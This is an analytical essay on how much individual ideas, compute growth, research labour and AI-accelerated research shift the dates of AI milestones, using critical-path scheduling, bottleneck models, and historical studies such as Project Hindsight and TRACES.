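Suppose a milestone arrives as soon as someone can use a certain amount of training compute, C*. If the compute in use starts at C₀ and grows g-fold a year, it reaches C* after

t = ln(C*/C₀) / ln g years

An idea with a gain of f lowers the requirement to C*/f. Subtracting the new date from the old one leaves

time gained = ln f / ln g years

C* and C₀ cancel, so we don't need to know how much compute the milestone takes, except to choose the right f if the gain varies with scale. An idea with a gain of 2 saves exactly the time compute takes to double.

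| Yearly growth in compute | Gain of 2 | Gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.76 years | 2.5 years |
| 4.1-fold | 0.49 years | 1.6 years |
| 5-fold | 0.43 years | 1.4 years |

Gundlach and colleagues use growth of 4.1-fold a year, an estimate for notable models up to 2024. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives a more recent estimate for frontier language models of 5-fold a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% range is 4-fold to 6-fold, which makes a 10-fold gain equal to 1.3 to 1.7 years of growth.

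Growth in training compute may slow, and each idea would then save more time. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a sensible limit of about nine months around 2027. Run length has been growing 1.4-fold a year. If it stopped growing, 5-fold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. Frontier companies have also taken a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI argues that once that share is large, their growth will depend more directly on total production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate, a tenfold gain would save two and a half years.

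The formula assumes that only compute improves. If other ideas also cut the compute requirement by a factor of a each year, the gap to the milestone shrinks by a factor of g × a each year, and the time gained falls to ln f / (ln g + ln a). *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a at about 2.8. With g at 4.1, a tenfold gain then saves 0.9 years instead of 1.6. The same paper compared the transformer's gain of about 7 with algorithmic progress alone, and so equated it with nearly two years of that progress. These estimates are comparable only if they assume the same background growth.

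### Having an idea early and having it at all

The formula compares a history with the idea to a history without it. Getting the idea earlier may bring the milestone forward by much less. If compute grows 5-fold a year, an idea with a gain of 10 is worth 17 months. For example, people with the idea might have enough compute for the milestone in month 40, and people without it in month 57.

| Idea arrives in month | Milestone arrives in month |
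|---|---|
| 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 60, or never | 57 |

Having the idea in month 30 brings the milestone forward by 17 months compared with never having it, but having it in month 20 instead wouldn't bring the milestone forward any further. The idea's timing determines the milestone's date only if the idea arrives between months 40 and 57.

This is the village with several escape routes again. One route needs the idea and a moderate amount of compute, and the other needs only a large amount of compute. The milestone's date is

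T = min( max(idea, cheap compute), expensive compute )

The two compute dates are ln f / ln g years apart, so a larger gain lengthens the period in which the idea can delay the milestone. If no amount of compute could make up for the idea, it is a strict prerequisite, which is the extreme case of an idea that reduces the compute needed.

An idea saves less time if it has a substitute. Suppose one idea has a gain of 8, and people without it would have used another with a gain of 6. At 5-fold growth per year, the first idea saves about 15 months compared with using neither. Compared with the substitute, its gain is only 8/6, which saves 2 months.

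The measured gain from an idea can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. For a question about dates, the right comparison is whatever people would have used without the idea.

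### Telling a gate from a saving

If a milestone's date depends only on the last of its prerequisites to arrive, most ideas have no effect on that date. If every idea instead reduces the compute needed and the gains multiply, each one brings every later compute-limited milestone forward, compared with a history without that idea. Suppose there are 36 hypothetical ideas, each of which reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2. If available compute grows 5-fold a year, each idea brings the milestone forward by about six weeks, and together they bring it forward by four years. Nobody would notice the loss of one idea, and no single idea would be the bottleneck.

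The simplest way to test whether an idea was necessary or only saved compute is to give the old method more compute. The idea was necessary if the old method levels off below the target, and only a saving if it eventually gets there. Gundlach and colleagues allow for a plateau in their definition: when a method's performance stops improving, the gain over it is undefined, or loosely speaking infinite. A milestone's history can give similar evidence. If a rich laboratory reached it without the idea while a poorer one needed the idea, the idea was a saving. If several well-funded groups were stuck and all succeeded within months of the idea's publication, the idea looks more like a necessary one, though a large saving could produce the same pattern.

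Removing ideas from a finished system, one at a time and then together, gives more information. Suppose two ideas together cut the compute 10-fold.

| How the ideas combine | Extra compute without one idea | Product of the two single removals | Extra compute without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary for any benefit | 10× | 100× | 10× |
| Gains multiply equally | 3.2× | 10× | 10× |
| Either is enough | 1× (none) | 1× | 10× |

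When ideas need each other, multiplying the single removals exaggerates their joint effect. When they replace each other, it hides the effect.

Gundlach and colleagues ran this test on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced its components with older versions one at a time and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Multiplying the results for four changes made since 2017 gives an expected 3.55-fold gain, but the gain measured by reverting all four together was 1.33-fold. For the full move from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying gives 21.7-fold, while the measured gain was 7.9-fold. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the four changes would be worth 11 months by multiplication but little more than 2 months by direct measurement.

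They suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine in a modern car might do worse than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Testing parts one at a time would then exaggerate how much each new part contributed.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the joint figures come from curves fitted across many model sizes, and individual training runs give 2.7 instead of 1.33 and 5.9 instead of 7.9. The models were also tiny by current standards. But both sets of figures fall short of the product, so these ideas depend on each other to some extent. None of them looks like a strict prerequisite, because the small transformer still reached the target when any one of them was left out, usually with less than twice the compute.

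### Bottlenecks of intermediate strength

The economist Benjamin Jones has a model in which one number sets how strongly the weakest part holds back the whole. In Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the rate of progress depends on the output r of many research tasks, combined by a generalised mean:

rate ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The parameter θ (theta) measures the strength of bottlenecks. As θ falls towards −∞, the mean approaches the minimum, so only the slowest task counts. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, at 0 the geometric mean, where gains multiply, and at 1 the ordinary average. Jones's model uses negative values of θ, so its range runs from the minimum up to, but not including, the geometric mean.

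Suppose two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1, and one of them improves.

| θ | Type of mean | One task 10 times better | One task infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | Geometric | 3.2 | no limit |
| 1 | Ordinary average | 5.5 | no limit |

At θ = −1, every improvement helps, unlike in a strict prerequisite graph, but improving a single task can at most double the total. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

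Jones also lets a laboratory move its budget to where it is most useful. Suppose machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending, θ is −1, and the machines become infinitely productive, so that only the other two thirds of the work limits progress. Removing the machine tasks from the harmonic mean makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and moving the machine budget to the other tasks multiplies the speed by 1.5 again, for a total of 2.25. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and microscopes, buildings and other equipment don't improve, infinitely productive AI makes progress only 1.44 times as fast.

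Widening the range of tasks that machines can do has a much larger effect. If infinitely productive machines also took over 25% of the human research tasks, progress could become up to 4 times as fast. If they took over 90%, it could become up to 225 times as fast. By the same logic, small improvements to all the steps that hold up a milestone can achieve more than a huge improvement to one of them.

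The model gives rates of progress, so to get dates from it we have to assume how much work is left. If a milestone is 36 months away at the current pace, a lasting 2.25-fold speed-up shortens the wait to 16 months and a 1.44-fold speed-up shortens it to 25, provided nothing else changes.

Jones's main evidence for θ is earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ was negative in every field and about −1 in the median one. Those estimates come from differences between the people on a research team, so applying them to machines, or to ideas such as attention and RLHF, is an extrapolation.

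He adds a rough test, which is to ask whether progress exploded when some important task became vastly easier. A computer can now run in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. That is good evidence against a θ near 1 in economics, but it can't distinguish −1 from −3. A better estimate would come from the experiment Jones proposes, in which researchers deliberately vary the effort on each task and measure the result. The removal tests of Gundlach and colleagues are a small step in that direction for AI ideas. In those tests the joint effect fell short of the product, as it would with a negative θ. At θ = 0 the two would be equal.

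## What changes when researchers are scarce and advances help one another?

The rule for how far a milestone moves assumes that someone is free to start each advance as soon as its prerequisites are in place, that an early advance doesn't change how long the others take, and that no two advances improve each other. AI research breaks each of these assumptions to some degree, so an advance with slack can still bring a milestone forward or even delay it.

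### Too few people for all the work

Suppose N equally able teams share the work. Let W be the sum of all the durations and L the length of the longest chain. Then

time to the milestone ≥ max(W/N, L)

N teams can do at most N months of work in a month, and extra teams can't finish a chain in less time than its steps take in sequence. In the invented example, the four durations add up to 86 months, so one team would need at least that long. The longest chain takes 48 months, so no number of teams could finish sooner than that.

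| Teams | W/N | Longest chain | Milestone arrives in month | If the architecture idea takes 10 months less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 48 | 86 | 76 |
| 2 | 43 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 3 | 29 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

The architecture idea has no drag, but with a single team it brings the milestone forward by the full 10 months because the team starts its next job sooner. With two teams, the critical-path rule is exactly right again.

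When the total amount of work sets the milestone's date, saving one person-month on any advance brings the date forward by about 1/N months, where N is the number of researchers. In a field of 1,000 researchers, an idea that saves ten person-years brings it forward by less than four days. Every advance therefore has some effect on the date when researchers are scarce, but the effect is large only if the idea saves work for many people.

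The AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses the same distinction to argue against safety research that also makes AI more capable. In his toy model, learning to align advanced AI (to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend) takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 are in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 are in four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. So W is 1,000 and L is 25. Adding people shortens the work until there are 40 of them, after which it still takes 25 years. If advanced AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years for alignment, which is too little even if that research completes all the five-year pieces.

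One person who replied to Soares asked whether building advanced AI also has a long serial part. If it does, safety researchers who contribute only to the parallel part hardly bring advanced AI closer. This applies the critical-path rule to the other milestone, and it is a good objection to any blanket claim that capability research leaves less time for alignment. Another reply was that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineers can divide their work much better, as they do in wartime. The answer was that alignment researchers are still looking for the right concepts and have no well-specified engineering problem to divide. A third reply was that somebody has to know which work is serial before giving it priority, and they may only learn this from the parallel work. The toy model's arithmetic is sound, but its conclusion depends on the 25 years, which are an invented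 figure.

AI systems that do research could make N enormous. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026, Epoch AI) argues that this would help less than standard growth models imply. Two research teams that do the same work produce only one result, whereas adding a second identical factory doubles output. Improvements also take several rounds of finding, building and testing, so no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. AI experiments have the same limit because a training run is a long series of computations, each of which depends on earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten a single run. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid duplicating each other's plans and to learn from each other's results.

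Trammell treats this limit as changeable. Better ways to divide and recombine work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, let more researchers be useful at once. If these methods improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has studied which case applies.

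*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes a stricter view, in which new insights come one after another and extra agents don't help at all. It still allows for rapid progress, because an AI system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such thinking in under four days, which would shorten L itself. This conclusion comes from a model, and nobody has yet measured how much insights have to come in sequence.

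The critical-path rule therefore becomes more accurate as the number of researchers grows. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and other inputs has usually slowed technology more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. If that was true of AI in the 2010s, ideas off the critical path also made milestones arrive sooner, though usually not by much, because they freed people for other work.

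### When an improvement makes the whole finish later

When workers are scarce, shortening a project's jobs can make the project finish later. The lecture slides *Scheduling Anomalies* illustrate this kind of effect with a nine-job example that they credit to the mathematician Ronald Graham. Job 1 takes 3 months, and jobs 2, 3 and 4 take 2 months each. Jobs 5 to 8 take 4 months each and can't start until job 4 is done. Job 9 takes 9 months and can't start until job 1 is done. Three teams work from a fixed list in numerical order. Whenever a team is free, it starts the first job on the list that is ready and works on it until it is done.

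| Change | Longest chain (months) | Project finishes in month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Every job 1 month shorter | 10 | 13 |
| Jobs 5 and 6 no longer need job 4 | 12 | 16 |
| A fourth team | 12 | 15 |

In the original project, a team becomes free in month 3, when job 9 is the only job ready. It starts job 9 at once and finishes in month 12. With a fourth team, job 4 is done by month 2, so jobs 5 to 8 are ready earlier. They are higher on the list than job 9, so no team starts job 9 until month 6. The critical path is still 12 months long, and the four teams could still finish in month 12 if one of them gave job 9 priority.

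Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, proved how bad this can get. If the number of teams goes from N to N′, while jobs get no longer and no new requirements appear, then

new finish ÷ old finish ≤ 1 + (N − 1)/N′

With three teams before and after, the limit is 1.67. The proof uses the bounds on both work and chain length. Whenever a team is idle in the new schedule, some other team is doing a job from one particular chain, because otherwise the idle team could start the next job in that chain. Total idle time is therefore at most N′ − 1 times the chain's length. The chain can't be longer than the old finish time T, and the total work can't be more than N × T. If T′ is the new finish time, work and idle time add up to N′ × T′, so N′ × T′ ≤ N × T + (N′ − 1) × T, which gives the limit.

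Graham also constructed cases that come arbitrarily close to the limit. In one of them, shortening the jobs delays three teams' finish from about 3 units of time to about 5. Reordering the list doesn't help there, because under the rule a team can't wait for an urgent job while any other job is ready. With three teams, always picking the job at the head of the longest remaining chain can still take up to 1.5 times as long as the best schedule.

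Unlike Graham's processors, researchers can drop a project, wait for a better one or change their priorities when something new comes up. The nearest thing to a fixed list is probably a laboratory's queue for computer time, or a fashion that draws people to whatever has just become possible while slower work is left undone. Graham mentions early simulations in which differences of 10% or more were common, but the simulated computers followed the rule exactly. To show that an early AI idea delayed a later milestone in this way, a historian would need evidence that people left work the milestone depended on. An earlier advance can do harm only when there are too few people for all the work, and even then a strong effect seems unlikely because researchers can change course.

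### When very few advances are critical

Vazquez and colleagues found that larger construction schedules had a smaller share of critical tasks, so they conclude that the critical path is of limited use in large projects. They instead use percolation theory, the mathematics of how something spreads through a network when each link passes it on only some of the time.

For each schedule they measured p, the share of arrows whose slack was smaller than the delay of the activity before them. Delays can spread widely once p is above 1/k, where k is the average number of activities that directly follow an activity. If each activity leads to two others on average, the threshold is one half. Some projects above the threshold still had very few serious delays, as the theory predicts, because whether a cascade gets going depends partly on chance.

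The date rule still holds in all of those schedules, because the project still ends when its longest chain ends. But watching only the chain that was longest in the original plan fails, because enough delays elsewhere can make another chain the longest, and this matters for forecasts of AI progress. For a past milestone, the durations no longer change, so the rule still holds, although historians may disagree about what those durations were.

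Small gains, unlike delays, always stay below this threshold. Ignoring ties, each advance has at most one prerequisite that arrived last, and it can come slightly sooner only if that prerequisite does. The advances at the start of the graph have no prerequisites, so a small gain in one advance directly brings forward, on average, fewer than one other.

### When parts of a technology improve together

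Prerequisite graphs can't contain loops, but many apparent loops disappear if each version of a technology has its own node. For example, this year's chips run the model that helps engineers design next year's chips, which run a better model. With a node for each version, this sequence has no loop, and its critical path is well defined. Separate nodes don't help if engineers can't change one part without changing others at the same time.

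McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model a technology of this kind. It has n components, each with a cost, and a change to one component also changes the costs of some others. At each step, an innovator picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and for all the components that depend on it. The innovator keeps the new design only if those costs add up to less than before. If every change affects d components, the total cost after t attempts eventually falls as

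cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The number of components n affects the early stages but not the long-run rate. The connections matter because a low total needs low costs for all d components in the same draw, which becomes very rare as costs fall. With γ = 1:

| Components that change together (d) | Factor by which 10 times as many attempts cut the cost | Increase in attempts needed to cut the cost tenfold |
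|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10× |
| 2 | 3.2 | 100× |
| 4 | 1.8 | 10,000× |

Some components are usually connected to more of the others. Each component improves mainly through the easiest change that affects it, meaning the one that involves the fewest components. The component whose easiest change involves the most components improves most slowly, and in the long run it sets the rate for the whole technology. The calculation finds the smallest number of components involved in any change that affects each component, then takes the largest of these numbers. Dates in a graph with alternative prerequisites are calculated in much the same way, with a minimum and a maximum.

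McNerney and colleagues also found that the number of bottlenecks affects how smooth progress looks. When four components were equally slow to improve, costs fell steadily. When a single component was slower than the rest, costs stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply on the rare occasions when it improved. In this model the sharp drops happen by chance and no prerequisite is missing, so a sudden jump after years of stagnation is weak evidence that a missing prerequisite had just arrived.

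The simulations agree with the formula, and the formula has the same shape as many real cost curves. Costs in industry commonly fall by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, which corresponds to a γd of about 3. This match isn't strong support for the model, because a technology with independent parts that are hard to improve gives the same curve as one with easier parts that depend on one another.

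The critical-path rule fails for such a technology because no component is ever finished, so no chain of components can finish last. The slowest component still limits the overall rate of improvement, so speeding up components that already improve quickly matters little in the long run. An idea that lets engineers change the slowest component without disturbing the others would speed up all later progress, even if it brought no immediate saving.

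### When an advance speeds up later research

Some advances shorten the research that comes after them. A good programming assistant isn't a prerequisite for a new training method, but it may help people find the method sooner. The formula for the shift leaves out this effect because it keeps every other duration fixed.

Suppose a tool arrives in month s and makes all remaining work k times as fast. A milestone that would have come in month T then comes in month

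s + (T − s)/k

If a tool that makes all work k times as fast comes one month earlier, the milestone comes 1 − 1/k months earlier. That is half a month for a tool that doubles the speed, and a fifth of a month for one that makes work 1.25 times as fast. The tool can have this effect even if it isn't on any chain of prerequisites for the milestone. The invented example shows how much the effect depends on the tool speeding up all the work.

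| Tool | Milestone if the tool comes in month 20 | Milestone if the tool comes in month 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 |
| Doubles the speed of all work | 34 | 29 |
| Doubles the speed of everything except affordable compute | 45 | 45 |

The tool in the last row shortens only the final 6 months of work. The milestone still waits until month 42 for compute, so getting the tool in month 10 instead of month 20 doesn't bring the milestone any sooner.

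AI itself is now such a tool. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which the evaluation organisation METR gave people eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups used AI, so the speed-up over working without it could be larger. But AI should help most on a single, well-defined task like this one.

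The effect on a whole company is harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

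If the 80% figure is right, AI tools alone would speed up progress to about 1.8 times its rate without them. At that rate, having the tools a month earlier brings a later milestone forward by about 0.4 months, whether or not the ideas behind the tools were prerequisites for that milestone.

A company speeds up much less than its researchers do. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimated that engineers working 1.6 times as fast made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other labour, experiments and training compute. METR's figure has superseded that estimate of the pace, but the same reasoning implies that researchers are now working much faster. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must work roughly 4 to 9 times as fast to double the overall pace. The speed-up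 needed may now be about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, which is different from having ten times as many researchers. Extra researchers reduce W/N, but faster ones also shorten every step of L that humans do. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same acceleration by hiring.

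Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. The paper's formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computers that run experiments. Making labour ten times as productive then speeds up software progress 3.5 times if compute stays the same, and ten times if compute also grows tenfold. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Once Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The same problem arises when dividing credit between two advances that come early together. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers faster, an earlier AI tool would have brought both gains forward, and METR's larger share is closer to the right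 answer when the question is about dates.

How far such acceleration can go depends on the slowest work that AI leaves unchanged. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the improvements AI can contribute to take very different amounts of time. An agent can redesign its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick improvements cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so their gains would probably run out if the rest stayed the same. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a year is much shorter than the time the slowest improvements could take.

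The critical-path rule fails to show how much an early advance mattered for milestones since late 2025, because it leaves out the advance's effect on the speed of later research. The rule is much more reliable for the years between the transformer and the first widely used chat assistants, when AI did little of the research. But an idea from those years that didn't make the first chat assistants arrive sooner may still have made today's research tools arrive sooner, along with much of what researchers have found since.

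## How are prerequisite graphs drawn, and how far can they be trusted?

People have drawn prerequisite graphs from interviews, citations, lists of ingredients and expert opinion. The date rule depends on whether the later advance would have had to wait without the earlier one, and none of these sources records that. Each records something easier to observe, so a graph can be trusted only as far as that observation shows that the later advance needed the earlier one.

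| Method | What an arrow records | How it can mislead about dates |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing back from a finished innovation | Someone who worked on it named the earlier work as a source | The same thing might have been available elsewhere |
| Citation records | The later paper cites the earlier one | Authors cite much that they could have done without |
| Component lists | The product contains the component | Another component might have served |
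| Expert maps | Experts expect the first advance to help with the second | Researchers may take another route |
| Serial forecasts | A forecaster puts one milestone after another | The work may go on in parallel |

### Tracing weapons back to their sources

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether the roughly $10 billion it had spent on research since World War II had improved its weapons. Teams of its own scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a cargo aircraft. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering gave the final account in *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969).

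Each team compared a system with its predecessor and looked for anything new. They asked the engineers who had used a new component where the idea came from, then asked the people those engineers named, and continued until they reached an originator. They counted "events", a term that covers the conception of an idea and the first demonstration that it could work. An arrow in such a trace means that knowledge passed from one group to another.

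The teams documented 710 events, probably between a third and a half of those that a more exhaustive search would have found. They classed 91% as research in technology and 9% as research in science. In 1967 Sherwin, the defence official who oversaw the project, and Raymond Isenson, its director, reported that 0.3% of the events, or about two, came from undirected science, meaning research with no application in view.

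Two teams studied the same torpedo independently, which gives some idea of how repeatable the tracing was. One team investigated almost 40% more events than the other and covered about 90% of the other's list, so both teams included only about 60% of the events that either found. The proportions (who paid, who did the work, what it cost) were nearly the same in both studies. This kind of tracing therefore gives fairly stable percentages, but it is much less reliable about whether a particular event belongs in the graph.

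Some events were also easier to find than others. The team that studied Minuteman II thought that companies were quicker to supply records of their contributions than government laboratories, which had less time, poorer records and less to gain. The teams also accepted a group's claim to have invented something if the group and its managers believed it. That was reasonable for a study of management, but it is a problem for a prerequisite graph, because if somebody else had already had the idea, losing the group's work might have delayed the weapon very little.

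The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering gave every event in a weapon equal weight because the improved weapon needed all of the advances together, which amounts to the AND rule for prerequisites. A transistor would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors had been large and leaky and the power had come from lead batteries. But the more advances a weapon needs, the fewer of them are likely to have determined its date. The new howitzer used five to seven events, the step from Minuteman I to Minuteman II about 50, and the Mark 56 sea mine more than 100. If all 100 were necessary for the mine, most of them probably had slack. A count of events therefore shows who contributed to the weapon but not whose work delayed it.

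About 41% of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind Minuteman II, came after engineers had started to develop the weapon. These late events are the most likely to have delayed it, although some may have finished with months to spare. People also knew their own prerequisites poorly. Development of Lance, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 cargo aircraft began only after assurances that the necessary science and technology were in hand, but the dates of the events show that they weren't. The office attributes this to engineers extrapolating from experience, sometimes too optimistically.

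The study has two further gaps that matter for counterfactual questions. The teams did not set out to find alternative technologies, though the office thought that one alternative could very rarely have served every user. They also started only from systems that the military had developed, so they missed advances that had looked equally promising but led nowhere. A cancelled project can still supply prerequisites. The Navaho missile never entered service, but tracing the origins of guided missiles, aircraft and nuclear submarines almost invariably led back to it or to earlier work.

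### Why a second study reached the opposite conclusion

The early Hindsight results alarmed funders of basic research. One such funder, the US National Science Foundation, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The result, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way of studying reactive molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas).

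Its teams sorted events by motive. "Non-mission" research was done for knowledge, without special regard for its use, "mission-oriented" research was done for a specific application, and the rest was development. About 70% of the events were non-mission research. The trace of magnetic ferrites, which were used in computer memory, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895. It then covers work on ceramics, telecommunications and the theory of magnetism, with gaps of many years, and ends with their first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

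| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 military systems, mostly improved versions of older ones | 5 civilian innovations, each new when it appeared |
| How far back | To the predecessor, or to about 1945 (1935 for some science) | As far as the 1850s |
| Where the trace ends | Development of the improved system | First introduction of the innovation |
| Main result | 91% technology, 9% science | About 70% non-mission research |

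The usual explanation for the disagreement is that Hindsight did not look back far enough. The figures in TRACES allow a rough test. Of its non-mission events, 70% had already happened 20 years before the innovation. A 20-year window would therefore keep only 30% of them, or 21 of every 100 events of all kinds. Of the other 30 events in each 100, it would keep all 30 if none were that old, or about 19 if they were as spread out as the mission-oriented ones, 38% of which were. The share of non-mission research would then be

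21/(21 + 30) = 41% to 21/(21 + 19) = 53%

So a short window lowers the share from 70% to about half. This large drop still leaves most of the gap with Hindsight unexplained.

The choice of cases probably accounts for much of the rest. Hindsight compared each weapon with its predecessor, so it left out everything the two had in common, including the physics that made the first version possible. The first video recorder had no predecessor, so a study of it leaves nothing out for that reason. A longer window might not have changed much for improved weapons, because the events Hindsight found already become scarce towards the start of its window. Fading memories and lost files could also explain that scarcity, though.

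The two studies also classified events differently. Hindsight's rules counted the development of a new material as technology, whereas each TRACES team sorted its own events without such detailed rules and could have called the same work non-mission. Each study's result also favoured its sponsor's budget. I don't put much weight on either percentage as a general fact about innovation.

Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They said this science mostly reached engineers in condensed form, as established theory, textbooks and handbooks. That explains why interviews missed it. An engineer who uses Maxwell's equations learnt them at university and doesn't name Maxwell as a source.

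Whether an old discovery affected the date of a milestone depends on what happened in the years after it. If a discovery came 25 years before the innovation that used it, all 25 years may have been filled with necessary work, in which case the discovery could well have been critical. Or it may have sat unused for 20 years while the field waited for something else, in which case it had 20 years of slack. A trace that shows only the two dates looks the same in both cases, so a historian has to find out what people were doing in the gap.

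The same choices shape any history of AI. Tracing what is new in this year's chat assistant since last year's leads mostly to engineering, data and larger computers, while tracing the first chat assistant leads back through the transformer to neural-network research from decades earlier. Both histories can be correct, so a claim that "basic research" or "engineering" drove AI may only reflect which milestone somebody picked.

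### Following citations

Interviews are slow, but citations are already recorded for millions of papers. Hummon and Doreian introduced main path analysis, which uses citations to identify the main line of development in a field, in *Connectivity in a Citation Network* (1989). They tried it on the research leading to the discovery and confirmation of the structure of DNA.

The method has three steps. First, draw an arrow from each cited paper to each paper that cites it, so that the arrows follow the flow of ideas. Second, count how many routes from the oldest papers to the newest ones use each arrow. Hummon and Doreian proposed several ways of counting. In a simpler version that later became common, the count for an arrow from u to v is

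(number of routes from the oldest papers to u) × (number of routes from v to the newest papers)

The third step is to start at whichever of the oldest papers has the outgoing arrow with the highest count, then follow the highest-count arrow from each paper until reaching one that no paper in the set cites.

The result measures something other than a critical path, though it can look very like one. In an invented field, three old papers lead to a survey article, and three new papers cite the survey. The method in one of the new papers also needs a technique from a fourth old paper.

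| Arrow | Routes in | Routes out | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each old paper to the survey | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The survey to each new paper | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The technique to the new paper that uses it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine of the ten routes go through the survey, so the main path does too. The main path leaves out the technique, even though the new paper could not have existed without it and the paper's author could have managed without the survey. The count also doesn't include dates or durations. It is highest for papers that connect many others, and such a paper can still have years of slack.

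Authors cite for many reasons. Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames*, sorted citations in computational linguistics by purpose. In their hand-labelled sample, roughly half only gave background, and only about a quarter used or extended the cited work. Even a paper that uses one optimiser or dataset could often have used another, so the cited work is not necessarily a prerequisite. Citations also miss some real prerequisites. Few AI papers cite the people who made graphics chips cheaper, and authors stop citing an idea once everyone takes it for granted.

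Language models make it practical to label the purpose of every citation from the sentence around it, and so to build much larger graphs of which AI method extends which. The labels would allow background citations to be left out. They wouldn't show what researchers would have done if a paper they cited had come out three years later, because papers very rarely contain that information. Citation graphs are best for finding candidate prerequisites, which somebody then has to check by other means.

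### Counting what each component makes possible

The components of some products are known exactly. *Serendipity and Strategy in Rapid Innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) covers words made from letters, recipes made from ingredients, and software products made with development tools. In a graph of these products, an arrow means that a product contains a component, and nobody can make the product until they have all of its components.

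They measured a component's usefulness by how many products people could make with it and the other components they already had. The ranking changed as people acquired more components. An ingredient among the most useful in a small kitchen could fall behind in a large one, and a less useful ingredient could move ahead.

Suppose component A appears in 10 products that each need one other component, and component B appears in 100 products that each need three others. If each of the other components is already available with probability p, independently of the rest, then adding A makes 10p products possible on average, and adding B makes 100p³ possible.

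| Share of other components available (p) | Products possible with A | Products possible with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 72.9 |

B overtakes A when p² reaches 0.1, when people have about 32% of the other components. Before that, anyone who chooses the most useful component available will choose A, although B is eventually worth far more.

This is a warning for both directions of the AI question. An idea can look unimportant for years because the components it needs are missing, and a historian who judges it by its later usefulness may wrongly conclude that having it earlier would have changed a lot. B would have changed almost nothing in the early period, when progress depended on the arrival of the components B needed.

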